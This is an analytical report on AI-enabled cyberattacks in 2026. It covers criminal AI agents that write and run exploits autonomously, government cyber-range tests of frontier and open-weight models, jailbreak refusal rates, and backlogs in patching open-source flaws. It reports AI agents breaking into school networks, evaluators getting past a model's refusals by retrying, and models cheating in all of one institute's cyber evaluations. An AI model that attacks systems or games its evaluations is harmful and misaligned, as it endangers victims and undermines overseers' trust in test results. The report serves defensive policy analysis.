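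Four days passed between PaperCut's notice and the first break-in, but the attacker worked for only a few hours of that time. Organisations that installed the patch over the weekend were safe from this campaign, but they might have been too late if the attacker had started as soon as the notice appeared.

### What a faster exploit does to exposure

Suppose a water utility installs a patch 30 days after its release. If attackers have a working exploit on day 20, the utility is exposed for 10 days. If they have one on day 2, it is exposed for 28 days. The effect on other defenders depends on how quickly they patch.

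| Day the defender installs the patch | Days exposed if the exploit appears on day 20 | Days exposed if the exploit appears on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 9 |
| 30 | 10 | 28 |
| 180 | 160 | 178 |

Organisations that patch reasonably quickly but not immediately see the largest relative increase in exposure. One that restarts its computers on day 11 was previously safe but is now exposed. The utility's exposure nearly triples. For an organisation that updates twice a year, exposure rises by only about a tenth, because it was already exposed most of the time.

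Slower patching leaves systems exposed for longer, just as faster exploits do. The typical time to repair a flaw fully rose from 32 to 43 days, according to the 2026 edition of the yearly data breach report from Verizon, the American telecoms company (Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*). If an exploit appeared on day 20, that change alone would raise exposure from 12 to 23 days. Verizon's researchers think that difficulty keeping up with patches did more than AI to increase attacks through software flaws (CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*). However, their data end in October 2025, before any of the models in dispute existed.

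A longer exposure does harm only if an attacker finds the utility in that time. A small organisation could once hope that nobody would bother to attack it, but that hope is less reasonable when one person's agents can break into more than 200 systems in a day, as they did on 1 September.

### From break-in to damage

CrowdStrike (2026), a large security company, reports that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another on the same network, which it calls the breakout time. It says attackers were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes (Salivio, 2026, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*).

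CrowdStrike's average covers only intrusions it observed, and the company sells protection against intrusions. An attacker who reaches a second machine has not necessarily done damage, though a defender who stops the attacker at that point avoids most of it. CrowdStrike thinks AI is speeding attackers up, but the average cannot separate the effect of AI from other causes.

Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to another group, which might install ransomware. According to Mandiant, the typical time before that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the drop to the first group increasingly installing the second group's tools during the break-in. This change in how criminals cooperate doesn't require AI.

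However, Mandiant also found that attackers typically spent longer in a network before someone detected them, 14 days compared with 11 the year before. In espionage cases they typically spent 122 days. The longer stays probably mean that attackers are hiding better, but many defenders still have days or weeks in which they could discover an intrusion before it ends.

The PaperCut campaign shows how fast an attack can be when AI agents also handle the later stages. Where the attacker gained control of an organisation's whole network, it took between five and 144 minutes. At an American high school, it took seven. Nobody at a typical school is going to investigate an alarm that quickly, so the school would have to rely on automatic defences and on how well it had set up its network beforehand.

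However, GreyNoise saw complete control at only 12 of the 395 organisations, and the attacker left many of the others alone for days. In at least one case, a filter run by the internet company Cloudflare blocked the attack. But the agents had collected login details from 280 of the 440 systems, so some victims may suffer damage later.

### How soon criminals adopt new abilities

The delay between a new AI ability and its criminal use is hard to measure, because investigators can only date when they catch somebody. Google's regular reports on the subject give a rough timeline. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers using AI in late 2025 to get more done when scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software.

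In May the same group reported what it believed was the first zero-day exploit that criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a tool for managing computer systems. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but their own mistakes probably interfered, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). By September, Google had found a criminal who used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in under six hours, according to CyberInsider.

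In November Google described an attack system that needed no human action between the release of a patch and the attack. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop*, reports that investigators found it on a server the attackers had left exposed. The system, which Google calls exploit_agent, compared popular web software before and after each patch, drafted an exploit and ran it. It used several models, including some from leading developers. The server also held data stolen from victims, but the system was described as a "pilot" in a note in the files, so it may not have been in use for long.

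On this evidence, criminals went in about a year from using AI as an assistant to letting it run parts of an attack unsupervised. They were even faster to adopt ARTEX, free software that uses AI agents to test an organisation's security by attacking it. The FBI warned on 13 November that criminals had been using it since at least August against banks, hospitals, energy companies and government bodies. Moses, Amazon's head of security, reports that in October and November the company's decoy servers caught ARTEX agents run by criminals.

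The table lists the main documented cases. The oldest is the Chinese state-sponsored attack that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

| Case | What the AI did | Who established it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on roughly 30 targets, 2025 | Most of the tactical work | Anthropic |
| Zero-day exploit, reported May 2026 | Helped develop the exploit | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| Large-scale password theft, reported September 2026 | Built and launched the operation | Google, according to CyberInsider |
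| PaperCut campaign, August and September 2026 | Wrote the exploits, built the tools and broke in | GreyNoise, with supporting files from Blackpoint Cyber |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Studied patches, wrote exploits and ran them | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| ARTEX attacks, from August 2026 | Looked for simple flaws and exploited them | The FBI and Amazon |

The difference between six and seven documented cases would be small, and nobody knows how many have gone unnoticed. Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks cyber threats, concluded that attackers in the first half of the year had mostly used AI to improve existing methods rather than replace them with fully automatic attacks. The PaperCut and exploit_agent cases came to light after that period.

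Attackers' AI tools also often fail. Within days of a 21 October patch for two flaws in PHP, a language used to build websites, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. Defenders still had to work out which were real. Google's analysts add that the current tools "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch, though the analysts expect the tools to become stealthier.

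### Stolen passwords and old flaws

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think AI is a minor problem for most defenders. On this view, criminals mostly get in with stolen passwords or through flaws the victim should have patched years ago, and they don't need AI for either.

The part about passwords is now out of date. In Verizon's 2026 report, software flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way attackers got in, for the first time in the report's 19-year history, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The report is the broadest of these sources, covering more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). Two other firms also rank software flaws first in their own cases.

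| Source | Share of cases that began with a software flaw |
|---|---|
| Verizon, November 2024 to October 2025 | 31% |
| Mandiant, 2025 | 32% |
| IBM, 2026 report | 40% |

Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* gives the Verizon share, and ComplexDiscovery gives IBM's. In Mandiant's cases, stolen passwords accounted for only 9%, less than the 11% for phone calls that trick staff into giving access (SecurityWeek). But in all three sources, most break-ins still began with something other than a software flaw.

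The sceptic's argument is stronger for old flaws. Recorded Future's list of the flaws that attackers were using in August 2026 includes some from 2022 and 2023. Even in the PaperCut campaign, the agents took over some networks through flaws that had been public since 2021. AI attackers exploit neglected systems as other attackers do, but can attack more of them in a day. Google's analysts similarly write that the methods have stayed the same while speed and scale have changed.

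This weakens OpenAI's case for permissive models. A school whose main problems are an unpatched print server and staff who give their passwords to strangers on the phone needs someone to install the patch and a login method that resists phishing, rather than a model that will write exploits. Microsoft (2026) lists such login methods among the best safeguards. The evidence better supports OpenAI's subsidies, training and work through security firms. Even those have limits, because many utilities also lack staff who understand the physical systems they protect, as Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* reports.

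Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public did not protect the schools in the PaperCut campaign, because the attacker managed without the model. The restriction could only help protect targets that were too hard for weaker models, such as the core of Windows. That was still a real advantage in June, but how long it lasted depended on how soon other developers' models could attack those targets.

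## How long a restricted model stays ahead

A restricted model stays ahead only until people outside the programme can use something equally good. A competitor may start selling a similar model with safeguards that attackers have to get around. That obstacle disappears if somebody later publishes an open-weight model of the same strength. A competitor matched Mythos Preview on one kind of test in 16 days. In 2026 open-weight models were usually four to seven months behind the best closed ones, though the lag may be longer after a jump as large as April's.

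### The first model to finish the attack

Most of the public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the results from April. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on exercises AISI rates as expert-level. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

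Each exercise tests a single skill, while a real attack may take dozens of steps on several machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network) that imitates a company with about 20 machines. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, averaged 16 steps, or half of the attack. The gap between the two models looks smaller in these averages than in the number of full completions.

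The network was also an easy target. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model started with access to it and faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview, once inside a network, could attack at least small, weakly defended organisations by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. But AISI stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens, when the model was still making progress, so an attacker who used more tokens might have got further.

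Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is little evidence of how well it could attack the control systems themselves.

### Sixteen days to a comparable public model

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 around 23 April, about 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The release date is inferred from OpenAI's statement on 7 May that it had released GPT-5.5 two weeks earlier. AISI published its test of GPT-5.5 a week after the model's release. Willison (2026) linked to the results on 30 April and noted that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos but already generally available.

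GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. Axios reported AISI's first figure for the model as 2 successes in 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, gives 3 in 10, the same as Mythos Preview's score in April.

By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Its six completions of The Last Ones, against GPT-5.5's three, are weak evidence of a real difference, because two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large in Anthropic's favour almost one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that Anthropic was still ahead, since no other model had finished it. A company can keep improving a model while restricting it, so a competitor that matches the April version may still be behind the May version.

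The 16-day lead applies only to attacks on simulated networks. Mythos Preview's lead in writing exploits lasted longer. In late May it was still the only model to have gained full control in the ExploitBench test under the same conditions, which it did in 21 of 41 cases.

By July the strongest models averaged 20 of 41, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The average covers more than one model, so Mythos Preview was probably no longer the only one with this skill, though some of the others may also have been Anthropic's. If a competitor's model was among them, Anthropic's lead in this skill lasted between seven weeks and three and a half months.

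Restricting one model does little to stop competitors from catching up. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI, like Anthropic, sees attack skills as a by-product of general improvements, so a developer could build a similar model without trying to make it good at hacking.

### What a safeguarded competitor changes

GPT-5.5's release did not make all of its abilities available to everyone, because ordinary customers used it with its safeguards on. The July assessment switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability.

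If those safeguards worked well, attackers still lacked a model of this strength after 23 April, and the Glasswing partners kept their head start. But then Anthropic could perhaps have sold Mythos Preview with similar safeguards, and ordinary defenders could have used it for any work the safeguards allowed. If attackers could easily get around the safeguards, they had a model of nearly the same strength within weeks, and by withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic denied them little except its better exploit-writing.

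Either way, GPT-5.5 weakens the case for continuing the restriction, but it does not show that Anthropic was wrong to begin it on 7 April. At that time, the company had no safeguards it trusted and could not know how well a competitor's safeguards would work.

Safeguards probably stop some attackers and slow others down. OpenAI later tested two newer models with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, refused 59% of the requests, and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. At 59%, someone who kept trying would probably get an answer before long, unless OpenAI noticed and closed the account. GPT-5.5 is an older model and may have done better or worse.

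### How fast the best models improve

Mythos Preview would not have stayed exceptional for long, even if nobody else had caught up. AISI measures progress by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that models can complete.

AISI assigns a human completion time to each exercise in a set of self-contained security exercises. It timed experts on more than a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. Each model then attempts the exercises, and AISI calculates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

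AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. If the horizon is *h* today and the doubling time is *d* months, the horizon will be *h* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

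The February estimate does not depend heavily on any one model, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is left out. Using results from METR, a research non-profit, AISI calculates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI's exercises can hardly measure them. To find a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%, AISI needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. Only six of its exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and also solved the sixth when AISI removed its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI can't tell from results like these whether a model's horizon is 15 hours or 50.

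AISI uses a token limit to keep old and new models comparable, but the limit holds back the newest models most, because they benefit most from extra tokens. In a later post, AISI reported that raising such limits changes how fast the best models appear to improve. It also found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason to give little weight to small differences between scores. As of May, AISI did not know whether the two new models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

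Even the 4.7-month trend implies that a head start soon loses value. By late August the best models would handle tasks twice as long as those the best models could handle in early April. An organisation that still had only the April version of Mythos Preview would by then be well behind, so a company that wants to keep its partners ahead has to keep giving them new models.

### Models that nobody can restrict

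Once a developer has published an open-weight model, it can't check who uses the model, monitor what they do or withdraw it. Open-weight models therefore limit how long any restriction can work.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June, was the best open-weight model at the time. On the short exercises it matched Opus 4.6, released in February. On the cyber ranges it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

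DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other model in the comparison, was five months behind on the short exercises. On The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been among the best closed models. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them, but they are closer to a real attack than the short exercises are.

Safeguards barely interfered with these tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused an exercise, but the evaluators got past the refusals by retrying a few times. The open-weight models were also cheaper than Opus. A full attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but this would help only if V4-Pro sometimes got past the point where it usually failed.

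If a lag of four to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because its comparison did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic's announcement. The model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Moonshot later published the weights, TechInformed reports. Judging by that one early success, open-weight models took just over three months to catch up.

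| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Never | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Strongest US models by July | Up to 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Average results are a better guide than one lucky run, and they put Kimi K3 close to Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, and well below Mythos Preview. By then, four publicly released closed models had also completed the range, so completing it no longer meant that a model was among the best.

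Open-weight models were further behind at writing exploits. Neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 gained full control in any of ExploitBench's 41 cases, according to The Decoder, even though the test did not require them to find the flaws.

A test of finding flaws would be much easier for a model that was shown where to look. A small model might well notice the missing check in OpenBSD if someone gave it the few relevant lines of code, but Mythos Preview had to find those lines in an entire operating system. The small model's success would show that it could recognise the flaw, but not that it could have found it in the full system or built an attack.

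Barry's more recent estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also puts the lag at about half a year. It uses an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, scores as high as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. AISI and Epoch AI measure different things, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened since July, but it doesn't suggest that the gap is still closing either.

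Models that are half a year behind can still do a lot of harm. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) partly blamed "cheap, capable open models" for a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the weaknesses those attackers used were new.

### The December test

AISI spent much of 2026 building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a weak route through its earlier ranges but did not plant one in Zero Energy, so a model had to find its own way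 in.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, typically in 15.4 hours for $168. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

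Besides applying known techniques, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the highest level for cyber ability in OpenAI's safety policy. One of OpenAI's two definitions of that level is that a model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

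Zero Energy was better protected than The Last Ones, but it had no security team to detect and respond to the attack. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so although they had no login details, they in effect started as an intruder with a foothold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public versions would do.

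Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, but neither model solved any at the top level, Elite.

AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it on its first use. So by December, withholding the original Mythos Preview could protect very little, and the abilities worth restricting were those of newer models with their safeguards removed. AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so the result does not show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic.

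OpenAI was offering GPT-6 Astra to government employees by 10 September. If open-weight models are still four to seven months behind, one of similar strength would appear between January and April 2027. That is a rough projection, and another large jump could make the lag longer.

### Which forecast was closer

Both companies expected their lead to be short. In late May, Anthropic predicted that models at this level would be widely available in six to twelve months. OpenAI's Brockman later estimated that open-weight models were only a few months behind.

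Brockman's estimate fits the record fairly well, if "a few" can mean as many as seven. How well Anthropic's forecast fits depends on what "widely available" means. If the term includes models on general sale with safeguards, the forecast was too slow on network attacks, because GPT-5.5 had already been on sale for a month when Anthropic made the forecast. If the term means models that anyone can use without effective safeguards, the forecast period only began in late November 2026 and runs until May 2027. The usual lag of open-weight models suggests a slightly earlier date.

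OpenAI's forecast therefore looks somewhat more accurate overall, but Anthropic's may still prove right about exploits. In July, the best open-weight models wrote no full exploits in a test where Mythos Preview had written 21.

These forecasts differ less than the companies' policies do. A short lead would give Anthropic a reason to start with the organisations whose repairs protect the most people, and OpenAI a reason not to keep everyone else waiting.

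## Whether more access helps when repairs are slow

Both policies assume that giving defenders a strong model will make software safer. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has confirmed it, reported it to the software's maker, written a patch and installed it. If most flaws are delayed at one of these steps, giving the model to more people who search for flaws will mainly add to the backlog of unfixed ones.

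### Where the flaws pile up

The best public record covers open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic scans this software with Claude models and publishes a count for every step except the last. The table's May figures cover only Mythos Preview, while the November figures cover all Claude models.

| Step | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by a model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
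| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | No count | No count |

The top row counts candidates, which Anthropic defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced before anyone checked it. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that this rate covers only about 17% of the total and doesn't measure the rest. The confirmed flaws include some that somebody had already reported and some that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

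The longest queue is for review. In November, roughly 28,000 candidates were still waiting for a reviewer, and Anthropic had not sent them to maintainers. The company calls human review "the rate limiting step".

But faster review would mostly shift the backlog to the maintainers, who were already falling behind. Between May and November, the number of reported flaws rose by about 650 a month and the number of patched ones by about 100, so the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

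Maintainers had patched under 1% of the potential flaws in April and 1.7% in November. The share is low partly because nobody has told them about the flaws still in the review queue. Of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, maintainers had patched 6% by May and 12% by November.

### What the deadlines explain

Researchers who find a flaw usually wait 90 days before publishing it. If a patch comes out sooner, they publish about 45 days after the patch to give users time to install it. Anthropic follows this convention, so the longest normal wait is 135 days, for a flaw patched on day 90. Anthropic can also change the deadlines, as VulnCheck noted in June.

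In its May progress report, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the 90 days still lay ahead, some maintainers had probably released patches without announcing them, and the people who repair software were already overloaded.

The November figures allow a rough check of the first reason. By then, maintainers had had more than 135 days to fix each of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, which is very unlikely, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. Some of the reports were wrong or repeated others, so the share of real flaws fixed could be higher. Still, the deadline seems to explain only part of the shortfall.

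Maintainers gave priority to serious flaws. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 that Anthropic counted as high or critical, or 14%, and about 2% of the others. Most of the others were reported to maintainers without review, so some may not have been real flaws. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably excludes those not yet patched.

### Disputed counts

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. It reports 217 fixes, only 15 more than in early September, while Anthropic added 11,813 findings over the same period.

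Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number of entries Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while 629 is the number of reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The higher number is the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone but doesn't make its figures wrong.

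VulnCheck is less convincing when it takes the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months, but Anthropic defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of its own findings and uses "withdrawn" for flaws that were already known. The rise therefore mostly reflects Claude finding the same flaws more than once, and Anthropic says it had reported many of these repeats to maintainers.

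Researchers working separately sometimes find the same flaw. VulnCheck cites one in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of internet traffic. The security company AISLE had found it and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. This could be because the flaws were of little use to attackers, as VulnCheck suggests, or because most users installed the patches in time. The 442 entries are only about 0.5% of the year's total, so the people who fix software also have many flaws from other sources to repair.

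### Repairs inside companies

Glasswing partners have found far more flaws than the dashboard lists, because it leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

The May progress report arguably kept Anthropic's promise to report publicly within 90 days. On 6 October, Anthropic announced that partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws from April to July, according to The Hacker News. The figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate is uncertain because the partners that answered may have been the ones with the most to report.

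The 129,000 figure counts confirmed flaws, whether or not they have been repaired. Mozilla's 271 flaws are a rare case in which a partner's fixes are also public. Companies seem to repair their own code much faster than volunteers repair open-source projects. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal reporting process.

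### Why OpenAI's totals look so large

OpenAI's April figure for Codex Security was more than 3,000 repairs of serious flaws, which looks small beside the June totals in its *Daybreak* (2026). By June, the tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic process had judged more than 500,000 to be fixed.

| Programme | Found | Confirmed | Fixed |
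|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scans, to November | 37,966 | 6,009 | 629 |
| Glasswing partners, April to July | – | At least 129,000 | – |
| Claude Security, first three weeks | – | – | More than 2,100 |
| Codex Security, to mid-April | – | – | More than 3,000, critical and high only |
| Codex Security, to June | – | – | More than 70,000 marked by people, more than 500,000 judged automatically |

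The 629 flaws are in other people's projects, and most had to be reviewed and reported, then wait for a volunteer with spare time. Codex Security works inside a team's normal development process, where the person who reads the finding can often change the code. The table therefore doesn't show that OpenAI has repaired a hundred times as many flaws as Anthropic.

The companies also count different things. OpenAI's "findings" may include minor problems that no attacker could use. OpenAI does not explain in the announcement how the automatic process decides that a finding is fixed. If the process only checks whether the problem is still there, it might count a flaw as fixed when a developer deleted the whole file for another reason. The rise from 3,000 to 70,000 is also misleading because the 3,000 covers only the two highest levels of severity.

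In an early count published by OpenAI, Codex Security identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings over a 30-day period up to March (The Hacker News, 2026). The 3,000 repairs equal about 26% of the combined total, but this is not a repair rate because the two numbers cover different periods and perhaps different code.

### The work that reaches maintainers

Many important projects have very few people to repair them. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects. In 94% of them, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year.

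In *The next circle of security hell*, Górny (2026), a developer of the Linux distribution Gentoo, describes the load on maintainers. Even after they discard the junk reports, they have to decide how important each remaining one is and whether the suggested fix would break something else. A slow function might be a vulnerability in one program and harmless in another. Sometimes a flaw already has a public catalogue number and an inflated severity score, so security scanners keep flagging it and users keep asking about it, whatever the maintainer thinks.

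Better reports may not reduce this work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says maintainers used to receive mostly "slop" from AI models and now receive high-quality reports. A maintainer can close a worthless report in a few minutes, but a correct one needs a patch, tests and a new release. By May, several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

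Anthropic responded to the review queue with OSS Scanner, which sends reports without human review to projects that sign up for it. This shifts some of the review work from Anthropic to the maintainers, so it suits projects that have people free to check the reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

The curl project shows how much work that can be. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, needed hours to check the five findings from May, and only one was a real vulnerability, with low severity. VulnCheck reports that curl later assessed 25 of 34 published OSS Scanner reports and rejected 19 because they weren't vulnerabilities. The other six were low severity. Cornelißen says these numbers come from a LinkedIn post by Stenberg.

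curl is an unusually well-examined program, so other projects may get more useful results. Even so, a 94.2% confirmation rate is no guide to how many unreviewed reports a maintainer will accept. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

### What money and patching projects changed

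Both companies recognised early that slow repairs were a problem. Anthropic wrote in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and deploying the fixes, and that many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches. It also arranged to support Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that helps maintainers process reports. OpenAI wrote the same month that patching was now the bottleneck.

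Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security pays for patching and for methods that other projects can reuse, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. The fund pays in Claude credits, but many maintainers lack time. Although a model can draft a patch, someone who knows the project still has to check it. The Hacker News cites work by the companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new security risks.

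OpenAI's Patch the Planet deals with the shortage of people more directly by paying security researchers to check findings, remove duplicates and test patches before maintainers see them. The first five-day sprint produced hundreds of issues for review but only dozens of accepted patches. That is still a good rate compared with the 97 patches that open-source maintainers had made from Anthropic's reports by late May.

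Other organisations are also adding repair capacity. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes one such project, run by the IBM subsidiary Red Hat. Cornelißen runs a much smaller service that checks every finding and attaches a reproducible demonstration before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% now have a fix. This suggests that maintainers repair more when reports arrive in small numbers with good evidence, although Cornelißen has an interest in presenting the service well and 15 projects are a small sample.

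It is hard to tell how much any of this contributed to the rise in patches since May. Maintainers were fixing a larger share of reported flaws by November, but the number of unpatched flaws had tripled.

### A team that can fix 20 flaws a month

Suppose a team can confirm and fix 20 flaws a month but receives 100 reports. The backlog grows by 80 a month and reaches 480 after six months. When *r* is larger than *f*, the backlog after *t* months is (*r* − *f*) × *t*, where *r* is the number of reports that arrive each month and *f* is the number the team can fix.

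| Change | Reports a month | Fixes a month | Fixed after six months | Backlog after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 120 | 480 |
| Twice as many finders | 200 | 20 | 120 | 1,080 |
| Twice as many fixers | 100 | 40 | 240 | 360 |
| Five times as many fixers | 100 | 100 | 600 | 0 |

Doubling the finders makes the backlog grow more than twice as fast, and no more flaws get fixed. If the new finders report the same 100 flaws as the old ones, the result is slightly worse than no change, because the team loses time sorting out duplicates. Doubling the fixers doubles the repairs, although the backlog still grows by 60 a month.

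The example treats all flaws as equally important, which understates the value of more finders. Suppose ten of every 100 reported flaws are serious. A team that can reliably identify these fixes all 60 serious flaws reported in six months and can safely leave most of the backlog alone. With twice as many finders, 20 serious flaws would arrive each month, and the team could still fix them all. A team that works through reports in order of arrival would fix only about 12 serious flaws in six months, however many finders there were.

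More searching can therefore help a team that knows what to fix first. Claude's severity ratings don't help much with that, since they tend to be much higher than the maintainers'. A working exploit is better evidence of how serious a flaw is, which is a good reason to give permissive models to the people who confirm and repair flaws, even where a project already has more than enough people looking for them.

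### Who should get the model if repairs are the limit

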